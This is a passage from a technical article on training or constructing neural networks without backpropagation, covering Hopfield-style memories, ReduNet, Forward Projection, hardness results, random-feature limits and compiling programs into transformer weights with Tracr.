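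Blümel and colleagues raised the capacity to 1.59 patterns per unit in networks of 100 units, more than ten times the Hebbian figure, by replacing the formula with gradient ascent in each unit. During training, each unit receives the correct pattern as a second input and adjusts its own weights to increase the information about its output that the correct pattern and the other units both carry. No error travels back through the network, but the weights again come from a search. The capacity tests also started from the stored patterns themselves, so 1.59 measures how many patterns the network keeps unchanged rather than how many it can restore from corrupted versions.

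Another way to store more patterns is to change the energy function. In Hopfield's network, the energy of a state $\sigma$ is, up to a constant, minus the sum of the squared overlaps $(\xi^{\mu}\cdot\sigma)^2$, where the overlap is the number of units that match a pattern minus the number that don't. Krotov and Hopfield, in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016), replaced the square with a higher power, $(\xi^{\mu}\cdot\sigma)^n$. Suppose a state of 100 units matches one pattern at 90 of them, an overlap of 80, while an unrelated pattern has a typical overlap of 10. Squaring makes the right pattern count 64 times as much as the unrelated one. The fourth power makes it count 4,096 times as much, so it takes far more unrelated patterns to outweigh it.

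With power $n$, the number of patterns the network can store grows like $N^{n-1}$ if a few errors are acceptable. *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity* (2017) proves that replacing the power with an exponential function makes the capacity grow exponentially with $N$, while the network can still repair almost as much damage as the original. For patterns with only a few active units, *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) derives $N^n/(\log N)^n$ as the natural scale of the capacity. According to *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding*, the attention mechanism in transformers is a special case of these dense memories for a certain choice of function. In a language model, however, gradient descent supplies the weights that produce the patterns.

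A power above 2 involves three or more units at once, so a table of pairwise weights cannot hold the patterns. Krotov and Hopfield later rebuilt the network with pairwise connections by adding one hidden unit for each memory. The weight between a visible unit and a hidden unit is the visible unit's value in the hidden unit's memory, so a reader can copy the memories directly from the weights. However, *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) points out that the number of memories in this design can grow only in proportion to the number of hidden units. The paper's own design stores exponentially more memories than it has hidden units, but it is less readable because a hidden unit can no longer stand for just one memory.

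### What Hebbian weights reveal

The formula sets all the weights at once. In the original Hebbian idea, they change gradually while the network runs, which makes its memories much harder to predict. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (Essex, Janson and colleagues, 2025) studies a network of 81 units whose values vary continuously. Each weight drifts slowly towards the product of its two units' current activity, so it is roughly a running average of how much they have agreed recently.

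The network had 3,240 separate weights and was trained on six random patterns in rotation. Early on it had two attractors (states it settles into), one for the third pattern and one shared by the other five. Later the fifth and sixth patterns gained their own attractors, but the fifth then lost its own. At the end of training, the network had four separate memories, one blend of two patterns, and some spurious memories. With a second random set of six patterns, it learned all six separately. When Essex and colleagues switched the first network to new patterns, one of its old memories vanished abruptly after fewer than six presentations.

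They conclude that the weights together contain all the memories, but that nobody can extract an individual memory by computing a function of the weights. They had to find the attractors by running the network from the patterns, from points near them and from 1,000 random starting points. The four-unit example shows that this conclusion can be too pessimistic for very small networks with weights set by Hopfield's formula. In the network of 81 continuous units, though, a person can know the rule and the meaning of each weight and still not know which patterns the network has learned.

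Other Hebbian rules have the same gap between the meaning of a weight and the meaning of the whole. In the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network, a model based on theories of the brain, the weight between two units is

$$w_{ij}=\log\frac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are how often each unit is active and $p_{ij}$ is how often both are. If each is active 20% of the time and both are active 10% of the time, the weight is $\log 2.5$, or about 0.92, because they coincide two and a half times as often as they would by chance. Makridis, Fatouros and colleagues (2026), in *Native Explainability for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks*, call these networks a credible alternative to backpropagation, but found no systematic framework for explaining their decisions, and set out to provide one.

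### The Loughborough prototype

Natalia Janson, one of the researchers behind the 81-unit study, thinks the remedy is to stop building networks and design the landscape directly. In 2026 her team at Loughborough University published what the university's *End of ‘black box’ AI?* calls a blueprint for transparent AI. Their prototype, which has a "brain" and a memory, learned musical notes and short musical phrases without supervision, and picked out and stored colours from images such as cartoons. The university says the prototype learned continuously without losing old memories or forming false ones, and that its behaviour was traceable throughout. It also says the system is "still relatively simple" and needs scaling up.

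An earlier version is easier to examine in detail. Janson and Marsden (2017), in *Dynamical system with plastic self-organized velocity field as an alternative conceptual model*, compare the landscape to memory foam. It starts flat. Each input $\eta(t)$ presses a smooth dent $g$ into it at the place that corresponds to the input's value, and nearby dents merge. The height $V$ at each point $x$ changes according to

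$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}=-\frac{1}{t}\big(V+g(x-\eta(t))\big)-kV$$

where $k$ sets how fast the landscape forgets. To recognise an input, the system starts at its position and rolls to the bottom of the nearest valley.

They tested it on "Mary Had a Little Lamb", a three-note song that an amateur played six times on the flute. Valleys formed at 388, 434 and 490 hertz, close to the exact notes of 392, 440 and about 494. A four-dimensional version, which took four successive beats as input, memorised the phrases well enough to reconstruct the song.

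This system is transparent. When $k=0$, $V$ is minus the average of all the dents so far, so the landscape is an upside-down smoothed histogram of the inputs. Anyone can calculate how the next input will change it. But statisticians have long used smoothed histograms, as Janson and Marsden acknowledge when they compare their rule to kernel density estimation. Smoothed histograms also become unwieldy when the input has many dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, a landscape for four-beat phrases has 100 million heights, and one for a 100-pixel picture would have $10^{200}$. A computer could instead keep a list of the inputs and add up their dents when needed, but the list would grow with every input.

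The claim that such a system leaves no room for spurious memories is also too strong. It holds for single inputs, but in two dimensions, three equal dents at the corners of an equilateral triangle can produce a fourth valley in the middle if their width falls within a narrow range. The advantage over the Hopfield network is that we can calculate where the extra valley will be.

### ReduNet

To classify new images, a network usually needs features that group images of the same class and separate different classes. ReduNet, which Chan, Yu and colleagues described in 2022, turns this requirement into a formula for each layer.

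The formula starts from the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits it takes to record a set of feature vectors to within an error $\varepsilon$. For $m$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, placed side by side as the columns of a table $Z$, it is

$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{m\varepsilon^2}ZZ^\top\Big)$$

Vectors that spread out in many directions have a high rate. ReduNet is designed to increase the rate of the whole dataset minus the average rate within each class, weighted by class size. This difference is larger when the classes point in different directions. For example, take two classes with one example each, two dimensions and $\varepsilon=1$. If both examples are at (1, 0), the whole dataset and the average class both have a rate of 0.79 bits, so the difference is zero. If one example moves to (0, 1), the rate of the whole dataset rises to 1 bit while the class average stays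 at 0.79, so the difference rises to 0.21.

Each layer moves every feature vector $z$ one small step in the direction that raises this difference fastest:

$$z_{\text{next}}\;\propto\; z+\eta\Big(Ez-\sum_j \gamma_j\,\pi_j(z)\,C_j z\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\gamma_j$ is the share of the data in class $j$, and the layer rescales the result to length 1. The weights are the tables $E$ and $C_j$, where $E=\alpha(I+\alpha ZZ^\top)^{-1}$ with $\alpha=d/(m\varepsilon^2)$, and $C_j$ is the same formula applied to class $j$ alone. During construction, $\pi_j(z)$ is 1 for the example's own class and 0 for the rest. For a new input, the layer estimates $\pi_j(z)$ from how well each class accounts for $z$.

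Up to a constant, $Ez$ is the residual when ridge regression reconstructs $z$ from all the training features, and $C_jz$ is the residual when it uses only those from class $j$. Adding $Ez$ pushes vectors apart, and subtracting $C_jz$ pulls each vector towards its class, so we know what every layer is for, which is rare. A single entry of $E$ has a more technical meaning. It concerns how two features vary together when the others are held fixed, and after a few layers those features are themselves mixtures of mixtures.

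Each layer of ReduNet is a gradient step, but the step adjusts the features rather than the weights. The weights follow from it by formula, without any error coming back from later layers. Chan, Yu and colleagues reported that a constructed network correctly classified about 90% of test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A network of the same design reached about 93% when trained by backpropagation from random weights, and about 98% when backpropagation started from the constructed weights. Ordinary networks had passed 99% on MNIST years before. Some of the same researchers later designed a kind of transformer whose layer structure was also derived from a coding objective, but they used gradient descent to learn its weights.

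### How Forward Projection makes its targets

Forward Projection is newer and simpler. In 2026, O’Shea and Rajendran, in *Closed-form feedback-free learning with forward projection*, proposed giving every hidden unit a made-up target for every training example, then solving for the weights by ridge regression. If $a$ is the list of inputs to a layer and $y$ is the example's label, the targets for that layer's units are

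$$t=\operatorname{sign}(aQ)+\operatorname{sign}(yU)$$

where $Q$ and $U$ are tables of random numbers that stay fixed. Each target is −2, 0 or 2.

Suppose the images show clothes, and the label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. For a given unit, the term with $U$ assigns every class a random 1 or −1, say 1 for boots and −1 for shirts. The term with $Q$ adds another 1 or −1 that depends on the image itself. A boot's target would then be 2 or 0, and a shirt's 0 or −2. The ridge formula gives the layer's weights, using these targets instead of the correct labels. After a nonlinear step, the layer's outputs become the inputs to the next layer, and the procedure repeats with new random tables. Each layer needs only one pass through the data. On a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, training took 0.34 seconds, compared with 22 seconds for backpropagation.

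Both halves of the target are necessary. When O’Shea and Rajendran used the label alone, accuracy fell if the last hidden layer was large. With $c$ classes, the label half has only $c$ independent columns, so most units in a large layer are redundant. Adding random noise to the labels gave steadier results, but lower accuracy than adding the projected input. Plain random features, which skip the regression, did badly when the last hidden layer was small, because a few random projections are unlikely to capture the relevant information.

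Because ridge regression is linear in its targets, the weights also split into two parts. One part is fitted to reproduce a random projection of the input. The other is an ordinary ridge classifier that predicts the labels from the layer's inputs, with its outputs given random signs and added together. In a ten-class problem, the second part of each of the 1,000 units combines the same ten columns of weights. This fully explains where each weight came from, but each weight is a sum of two random mixtures and has no meaning on its own.

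Given the data and the random tables, an auditor can check each layer separately by putting its weights back into its equations, just as with a ridge readout. Exact deletion is harder than with a ridge readout. Subtracting an example's contribution corrects the first layer, but this changes the layer's outputs for every other example, so all the later layers have to be fitted again.

### How well it performs

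O’Shea and Rajendran compared Forward Projection with backpropagation and with several local methods, which train each layer without an error signal from the layers after it. Local supervision gives each layer its own small readout and uses gradient descent on that readout's error. Forward-Forward trains each layer to respond strongly to an input paired with its correct label and weakly to one paired with a wrong label. The tasks included recognising gene promoters, which are stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, from sequences of 251 bases, and detecting heart attacks from ten-second electrocardiograms (ECGs). These are the percentages of test cases that each method classified correctly:

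| Task | Forward Projection | Random features | Local supervision | Forward-Forward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) | 86.3 | 84.0 | 83.1 | 85.6 | 88.4 |
| Gene promoters | 81.8 | 72.2 | 79.7 | 75.3 | 87.4 |
| Heart attack from ECG | 86.5 | 83.4 | 86.1 | 69.4 | 94.9 |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 48.8 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 13.1 | 54.8 |

In every row of the table, Forward Projection did better than the local methods and worse than backpropagation. The gap with backpropagation is largest on the ECG task, where it might matter most. It works out to about 134 mistakes for Forward Projection and 50 for backpropagation on the 989 test recordings, while labeling every recording normal would have produced 268. Forward Projection's lead over local supervision also depends on the measure used. Local supervision had a higher AUC, the chance that a model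 ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, on three of the four tasks.

The method also worked in a small transformer that classified images as aeroplanes or cars. It classified 83.5% of the images correctly, compared with 75.9% for random features and 89.2% for backpropagation.

The ranking changed when there were very few training examples. Two tasks were sorting children's chest X-rays into healthy, viral pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia, and spotting abnormal blood vessels in retina scans. With up to 40 training images per class, Forward Projection had the best average AUC on both. With ten per class, it reached 76.6% on the X-rays, compared with 59.7% for backpropagation (guessing gives 50%). With five retina scans per class, backpropagation scored 86.8% on its training images and 61.8% on new ones, a sign that the network had memorised noise. Backpropagation stayed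 ahead at telling aeroplanes from cars with 25 to 100 images per class.

These results are fair for networks that start from random weights, as all of these did. Someone with ten X-rays would more often start from a large network already trained on other images, which would be harder to beat. With the fewest images, random features did about as well as backpropagation, so part of Forward Projection's advantage there comes from backpropagation's poor performance. The rest seems to come from its fitted hidden layers, which random features lack.

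### Hidden units as label predictions

O'Shea and Rajendran's main claim about transparency is that people can read the hidden layers as predictions of the label. To get these predictions, they undo the construction of the targets by subtracting the random projection of the input, $\operatorname{sign}(aQ)$, from the layer's values before the nonlinear step. The remainder should be an estimate of the label half of the target. The sign function has no inverse, so in practice they pass the remainder through a smooth substitute, tanh, then multiply by a kind of inverse of $U$ to get a score for each class.

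On the clothing images, predictions read from later layers were more accurate than those from the first layers. In the ECG network, which keeps track of time, the scores rose at the parts of the heartbeat a cardiologist would look at. In one patient they peaked where a segment of the trace was raised, in another where a wave was inverted, and in a healthy person they stayed near zero. Networks trained on only 100 retina scans per class highlighted fluid and scarring.

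To measure this, a doctor marked the diagnostically relevant parts of the first 15 heart-attack ECGs in the test set. The scores from the sixth layer separated marked from unmarked parts with an AUC of 0.61. GradCAM, a common method for highlighting the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, scored 0.59 on a network trained by backpropagation. Both are close to 0.5, the score for random guessing, and 15 recordings are too few for the difference between them to mean much. GradCAM did slightly better on a second measure.

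A label can be read from these layers because the regression put a label prediction into them. In the first layer, the reading is roughly what a linear classifier would predict straight from the input, with some error because the layer doesn't copy its random projection exactly. O'Shea and Rajendran warn that the reading may be uninformative if a layer fits its targets poorly, and suggest measuring the fit on the training data. An engineer can do this before building the next layer, and could catch a layer that relies on, say, a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. The scores would show that the layer responds to that corner, but someone would still have to work through the weights to find out how it combines the pixels there.

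## Proofs of what fixed features can and cannot learn

ReduNet and Forward Projection solve for each hidden layer separately, using a hand-designed goal for that layer. Neither finds the weights that give the whole network its lowest possible loss. There is probably no general formula for those weights, or at least none that a computer could evaluate in a reasonable time.

### Why the best weights are hard to find

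The smallest case is a single unit that computes $\max(0,\;w\cdot x+b)$, with no hidden layer. Suppose no target is negative. If some weights fit every example exactly, standard software can find them quickly, because each positive target gives a linear equation, $w\cdot x+b=y$, and each zero target gives a linear inequality, $w\cdot x+b\le 0$. If no weights fit exactly, we have to choose which examples should switch the unit on. Each choice of examples leaves a manageable least-squares problem, but the number of possible choices can grow exponentially with the number of inputs to the unit.

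Even this one-unit problem is NP-hard, according to the survey of earlier proofs in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026). No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A formula that was quick to evaluate would be such a method. Hidden layers make the problem harder. For fully connected networks with only two inputs and two outputs, finding the best weights can be as hard as solving an arbitrary system of polynomial inequalities. A purely linear network is just as hard to optimise if some connections are missing, but with every connection present the problem reduces to regression.

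Some of the difficulty comes from allowing weights with infinitely many digits. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) limited the digits, as computers do. The problem is then NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero like the units in the switch network. This means training is still hard, but a computer can quickly check the loss of a proposed set of weights. Deep networks whose units square their inputs are probably harder still. Squaring doubles the number of digits, so fifty such layers could turn a two-digit number into one with about two quadrillion digits. For these networks, even finding whether a single slope is positive or negative is probably intractable.

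Training a ReLU network of a fixed size is easier when each hidden unit feeds only one other unit. Brand and colleagues found an algorithm that trains such networks in time polynomial in the size of the dataset. The switch network qualifies, since both of its hidden units feed only the output. They also showed how to convert any other fixed-size design into one that is at least as expressive, has the same depth and can be trained in polynomial time. But *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest sufficient number of hidden units is NP-hard, even with one input and one output.

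These results concern finding exact optima in the worst case, and they limit gradient descent as much as they limit any formula. In practice, gradient descent avoids these limits by finding weights that are good enough.

### A convex version of the two-layer network

For one hidden layer of ReLU units, it is possible to guarantee the lowest loss without a formula. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, start from the fact that a unit is linear on the training examples that switch it on and zero on the rest. They list every possible on/off pattern, give each pattern two candidate units, and solve for all the candidates together:

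$$\min_{v_i,\,w_i}\ \tfrac12\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(v_i-w_i)-y\Big\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(\lVert v_i\rVert+\lVert w_i\rVert\big)$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs, one row per example, and $D_i$ keeps the rows that are active in pattern $i$ and sets the others to zero. Candidate $v_i$ adds to the output, and candidate $w_i$ subtracts from it. Extra constraints keep each candidate consistent with its own pattern. The penalty, whose strength is $\beta$, leaves most candidates at zero, and the remaining ones become the hidden units of an ordinary network.

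The problem is convex, so a search cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is higher than the global one. If the network has enough hidden units, the lowest loss equals that of the original problem with the usual penalty on squared weights.

The difficulty is the length of the list. The four switch examples have 14 patterns, if we treat the constant as a third input. A single unit can be on for any subset of the examples except two: the pair with exactly one switch on, and the pair with both switches alike. In general, $n$ examples with $r$ independent inputs have up to

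$$P=2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

patterns. For 1,000 examples, that is 2,000 patterns with two inputs and about $5\times10^{21}$ with ten. Pilanci and Ergen point out that nobody can remove this exponential dependence on the number of inputs unless all NP problems turn out to be easy. Adding layers increases the cost steeply. The bound for three-layer networks in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers* (2021) contains $n^{3(m_1+1)r}$, where $m_1$ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. With 100 such units and ten independent inputs, the exponent is 3,030.

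In practice, researchers draw a random sample of the patterns and ignore the rest. Pilanci and Ergen reported that this often did better than backpropagation, and *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) also reports good performance from a small sample. Researchers can also relax the problem, and *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives conditions under which the result is provably close to the best. Neither shortcut guarantees an exact optimum.

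A convex problem can still be hard to solve. Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found a different convex version that is NP-hard. They write that non-convexity often leads to black-box models with unclear inner workings. A convex problem improves algorithmic transparency, because a solver can prove how close its answer is to the best one. But the best answer may not be unique, since two hidden units that point in the same direction can be merged without changing the loss. The method also doesn't give any unit a meaning. Convex problems may still be solved by gradient descent, as in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, which used a stochastic version of it for the CIFAR-10 images.

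### One neuron that random features cannot copy

Fixed features avoid the hardness results because only the readout needs fitting. The cost is that some simple functions become very expensive to represent.

The best-known proof is by Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*. The target is a single ReLU neuron, $\max(0,\;w^*\cdot x+b^*)$, and the $d$ inputs are independent draws from a bell curve. The model is a weighted sum of $r$ random features $f_i$ with readout weights $u_i$. They proved that there are targets for which, with high probability over the draw of the features, a mean squared error of at most 1/50 requires

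$$r\cdot\max_i|u_i|\;\ge\;\frac{e^{cd}}{200\,d^4}$$

for some constant $c>0$. So either the number of features or the size of the largest readout weight must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. The features can be almost anything, including deep random networks and kernels centred on the training inputs, as long as somebody chooses them without knowing the target. *Approximate is Good Enough* (2020) later removed the escape through large weights and proved that the number of features alone must be exponential.

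In high dimensions, a random direction is almost never close to the right one. The chance that it falls within 60 degrees of a given direction is one in four in three dimensions, but less than one in $10^{62}$ in 1,000 dimensions.

This matters less for a linear target. With half as many random directions as inputs, the squared error for a linear target of size 1 is very likely to be at least 1/4, but $d$ random directions, where $d$ is the number of inputs, are enough to rebuild any linear function exactly. Sharply bent functions are harder to build because bends in different directions are nearly unrelated, and there are exponentially many of them. Yehudai and Shamir prove this by adding up about $6d^2$ ReLU neurons that share a direction to make a wave. Any feature chosen in advance has an exponentially small correlation with a wave in a random direction, so building the wave takes exponentially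 many features or enormous weights. If every neuron in the sum could be built with fewer features and smaller weights, the wave could be too, so at least one of the neurons must also need exponentially many features or enormous weights.

However, the theorem applies only to very precise copies. The target's weights have a total length of $d^3$, which is a million for 100 inputs, so its outputs can reach hundreds of thousands, while the typical error has to stay near 0.14. The permitted error also shrinks if the weights are smaller. The theorem doesn't rule out a rough copy made from far fewer features. It also leaves $c$ unspecified, so nobody can use it to calculate how many features a particular task needs.

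Gradient methods can learn a single neuron from such inputs. The proofs that Yehudai and Shamir cite mostly leave out the constant $b^*$, which the two did not expect to matter. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) showed in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* that it matters a good deal, finding cases where gradient descent fails and conditions under which it provably succeeds. *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (2020) notes that learning one neuron is not inherently difficult, since an older algorithm, Isotron, does it under minimal assumptions.

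A formula can learn this neuron. The training data in this problem contain no noise, so we can keep only the examples with a positive output. The neuron is exactly linear on those examples, and least squares recovers $w^*$ and $b^*$ from $d+1$ of them. This method uses the training labels to set the hidden unit's weights, which fixed features by definition cannot do.

### Any features and any inputs

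Real inputs, such as photographs, don't follow independent bell curves. Until 2026, every proof that learned features save computation assumed some particular distribution of inputs, so the advantage might have disappeared if a method had to work for every distribution.

The dimension complexity of a class of yes/no functions is the smallest number of features such that every function in the class is the sign of some weighted sum of them, on every input. Only the weights may change from one function to another. For functions that split the space of $d$ inputs with a flat boundary, $d+1$ features are enough, namely the inputs and a constant. A lower bound on dimension complexity applies to every possible list of features.

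Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Invited Open Problem*, asked whether a linear model can learn anything that gradient descent on a neural network learns under every input distribution. *VALG* (2026) gives a precise version: if a network with $S$ weights learns a class in $T$ steps, is the class's dimension complexity at most a constant times $TS$? The AI research system that the paper introduces made only partial progress on this question.

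The answer is no. The counterexample involves a factory with $m$ machines, each with $m^2$ switches. Every machine has its own fault, a particular combination of settings for some of its switches, and an alarm should sound if at least one machine's switches match its fault. The task is to learn the alarm rule from examples without being told the faults.

Patel (2026) took the first step in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*. An earlier theorem by Razborov and Sherstov implies that this class has a dimension complexity of at least $2^{cm}$ for some constant $c>0$. Patel showed that an algorithm can learn the class from about $2^{m^{2/3}}$ approximate averages over the data, ignoring logarithmic factors. If alarms and non-alarms are about equally common, some machine must cause a noticeable share of the alarms, so a rule about that machine alone does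 slightly better than guessing. Boosting, a standard technique, then combines many such rules into an accurate one.

Patel's algorithm does not train a neural network. In October 2026, Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that a gradient-based method can train a two-layer ReLU network to learn the same class under every input distribution. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, it takes at most

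$$\exp\!\big(O(m^{2/3}\log^2(m/\varepsilon))\big)$$

operations. For large enough $m$, this is far below $2^{cm}$.

The method changes the hidden layer only once. The network receives each switch as two inputs, one for "on" and one for "off". Its hidden weights start close to zero, and noise makes each hidden unit respond to a random handful of the training examples. The gradient step then moves each weight by 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, or leaves it unchanged if its gradient is zero.

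Suppose a machine has four switches and is faulty when switch 1 is on and switch 2 is off. Suppose also that a unit responds to only two alarms, with the switches set to (on, off, on, on) and (on, off, off, on). The step adds 1 to the weight of every setting that occurred in either alarm. The settings "1 off", "2 on" and "4 off" never occurred, so their weights stay near zero. On a new input, the unit's total is therefore a constant minus the number of these three settings that are present, so it falls by about 1 for each way the machine differs from what the two alarms had in common. "4 off" is irrelevant to the fault, and it would no longer be one of these settings if the unit also responded to an alarm with switch 4 off.

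After that step, the hidden layer stays fixed, and solving a convex problem gives the output weights, which combine these counts into a test for each fault. The hidden layer has to be extremely wide because few units respond to a useful handful of examples. But a person can state what the useful units mean, and could set their weights without gradients by picking a few alarms and listing the settings that never occur in them.

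The theorem matters more in principle than in practice. If every unstated constant were 1 and the target error were 10%, the network's bound would be lower than the bound for fixed features only for a factory with more than 300 million machines. Dimension complexity is also a strict standard, because it requires the right answer on every input for every function in the class. A much smaller set of features might get most inputs right for most functions. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary gradient descent, without the added noise, can achieve a similar advantage.

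### Where fixed features are enough

Sun, Gilbert and Tewari (2019) proved in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features* that a readout can approximate any continuous function if it has enough random ReLU features. The number needed depends on the function. Wang's theorem on random features covers smooth targets, which no method learns from data at a faster rate than random features do.

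Fixed features also do well on low-degree polynomials. Yehudai and Shamir proved that a wide network whose hidden weights barely move from their random values can do about as well as the best polynomial of degree $k$. For a fixed $k$, the number of units that suffices is polynomial in the number of inputs, but very large. For quadratics in ten inputs, it exceeds $10^{99}$ even with the other constants set to 1. This bound is surely pessimistic. Somebody who knows that the target is quadratic can instead list all 66 possible terms and solve for their coefficients.

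Whether random layers are enough for classification depends on the geometry of the classes. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, give conditions under which a linear readout can separate the classes after two random layers. They also describe a case where random layers fail at any depth. One class is a horizontal strip that extends infinitely to the right, and the other is a pair of parallel strips, one above it and one below. A random boundary is almost never exactly horizontal, so it eventually cuts across the strips. Two chosen units, $\max(0,\,y)$ and $\max(0,\,-y)$, are enough to separate the classes, since their sum is the distance from the centre line.

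Depth helps networks learn functions built from other functions. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, three-layer networks trained by gradient descent beat random features on such functions, but they also beat trained two-layer networks, so random features did worse partly because they had too few layers. Untrained layers can also help. Tian (2025) stacked fixed kernels, fitted only the outermost weights, and proved in *A Class of Random-Kernel Network Models* that for some functions two levels need far fewer random features than one.

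Gradient descent may succeed only where fixed features have at least some success. Malach, Kamath and colleagues studied the kernel whose features are the slopes of a network's output with respect to each weight, in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021). They proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a small error only if a related kernel of this type already does better than guessing.

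### Parity, and two different ceilings

Training by formula works on parity functions, but gradient descent is thought to fail on them. A parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of the bits in a fixed subset of its input are 1. The switch network computes the parity of two bits. The task is to find out from examples which bits are in the subset.

Write $s_i=1$ if bit $i$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then a linear equation in which only odd and even matter, so 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose three examples are (1, 1, 0) with output 1, (0, 1, 1) with output 1, and (1, 1, 1) with output 0:

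$$s_1+s_2=1,\qquad s_2+s_3=1,\qquad s_1+s_2+s_3=0$$

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives $s_3=1$. The second then gives $s_2=0$ and the first gives $s_1=1$, so bits 1 and 3 count. This is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations. For 100 bits, it needs slightly more than 100 random examples and about a million operations.

Fixed features do badly on parities. Barzilai notes that the dimension complexity of parities over $d$ bits grows exponentially with $d$, and that researchers strongly believe ordinary networks trained by standard gradient methods face a similar difficulty. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a guess that is wrong about one bit matches the target no more often than a guess that is wrong about fifty. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about how to improve the guess. Special networks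 can learn parities by gradient descent, but only because their designers made the training simulate an algorithm such as Gaussian elimination.

Once elimination has found the bits, we can write the network by hand. If $s$ is the number of relevant bits that are 1, the output is

$$s-2\max(0,\,s-1)+2\max(0,\,s-2)-2\max(0,\,s-3)+\cdots$$

which extends the counting network for two switches. Every weight has a known purpose. But the method is fragile, because one wrong label can make the equations contradict each other or lead to the wrong bits.

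The proved limits therefore apply to fixed features. Some functions need exponentially many of them, whether a formula or gradient descent fits the readout. None of these theorems limits training without gradients in general. Least squares on the positive examples finds the single neuron, a list of missing settings gives the fault counters, and elimination finds the parity. All three methods use the labels to choose the hidden weights. ReduNet and Forward Projection do too, so the theorems about fixed features don't apply to them.

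These exact methods are not general. Each works because somebody already knew that the answer was a neuron, a set of faults or a parity. Nobody knows what form the answer takes for recognising a face or continuing a sentence, yet gradient descent gets good results on both without being given one. No theorem shows that a method without gradients can't do the same, but every such method proven to work so far has started from a known form.

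## Programs compiled into network weights

Sometimes we know more than the form of the answer, because somebody has already written a program for the whole task. A compiler can then translate that program into weights without training data or search.

Most of these compilers produce transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention layers copy information from one token's list to another's, and feed-forward layers work on each list separately. Every layer adds its results to the lists so that later layers can use them. A compiler can give each entry in a list a name and a purpose, whereas a single entry usually means little in a language model trained by gradient descent.

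### From a program to matrices

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the programming language RASP in 2021 so that each of its operations matches a part of a transformer. An elementwise operation applies the same function to every token separately, such as checking whether the token is "x", and becomes a feed-forward layer. Two other operations, *select* and *aggregate*, move information between tokens and together become an attention layer. *Select* compares every pair of positions and makes a table of ones and zeros. For each row of the table, *aggregate* averages the values at the positions marked 1. If the values are 10, 20 and 30 and a row is (1, 1, 0), the result for that row is 15.

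Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, explain their compiler with a program that finds, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". With two of the variables renamed, it is:

```
is_x     = (tokens == "x")
so_far   = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", Tracr adds a start marker at the front and reserves one entry in the residual stream for each letter and one for each position. The letter "a" is at position 1, counting from zero, so its residual stream has a 1 in the entries `tokens:a` and `indices:1`. The entry `one` is always 1 and serves as a constant. The entries `is_x` and `fraction` start at zero.

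The first line of the program becomes a feed-forward layer. One hidden unit is enough, with a weight of 1 from `tokens:x` and a weight of 1 to `is_x`. After this layer, `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 for the four letters.

The other two lines become an attention layer with two matrices. The first, $W_{QK}$, gives a score to every pair of positions. Its main block is

$$100\times\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\1&1&1&0\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

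where the rows are the positions that receive information and the columns are the positions it comes from. Each 1 marks a pair for which the comparison in the second line is true. One more entry gives the start marker a score of 50 from every position.

The layer turns scores into proportions by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. For the letter "c", the scores are 100 for "x", "a" and "c", 0 for the last "x" and 50 for the marker. Since $e^{100}$ is far larger than $e^{50}$, the first three letters get a third each and the marker gets less than one part in $10^{22}$. The marker matters only when a program selects nothing, because the proportions must still add up to 1 and the marker then gets nearly all of the total.

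The second matrix, $W_{OV}$, determines what the layer copies. It has a single non-zero entry, a 1 from `is_x` to `fraction`. The letter "c" therefore receives (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/3, and the full output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Leaving aside the table that fills in the starting lists, the program has become 14 non-zero numbers, and a person can give the reason for each one. (Tracr then splits $W_{QK}$ into the two matrices that a standard transformer stores.)

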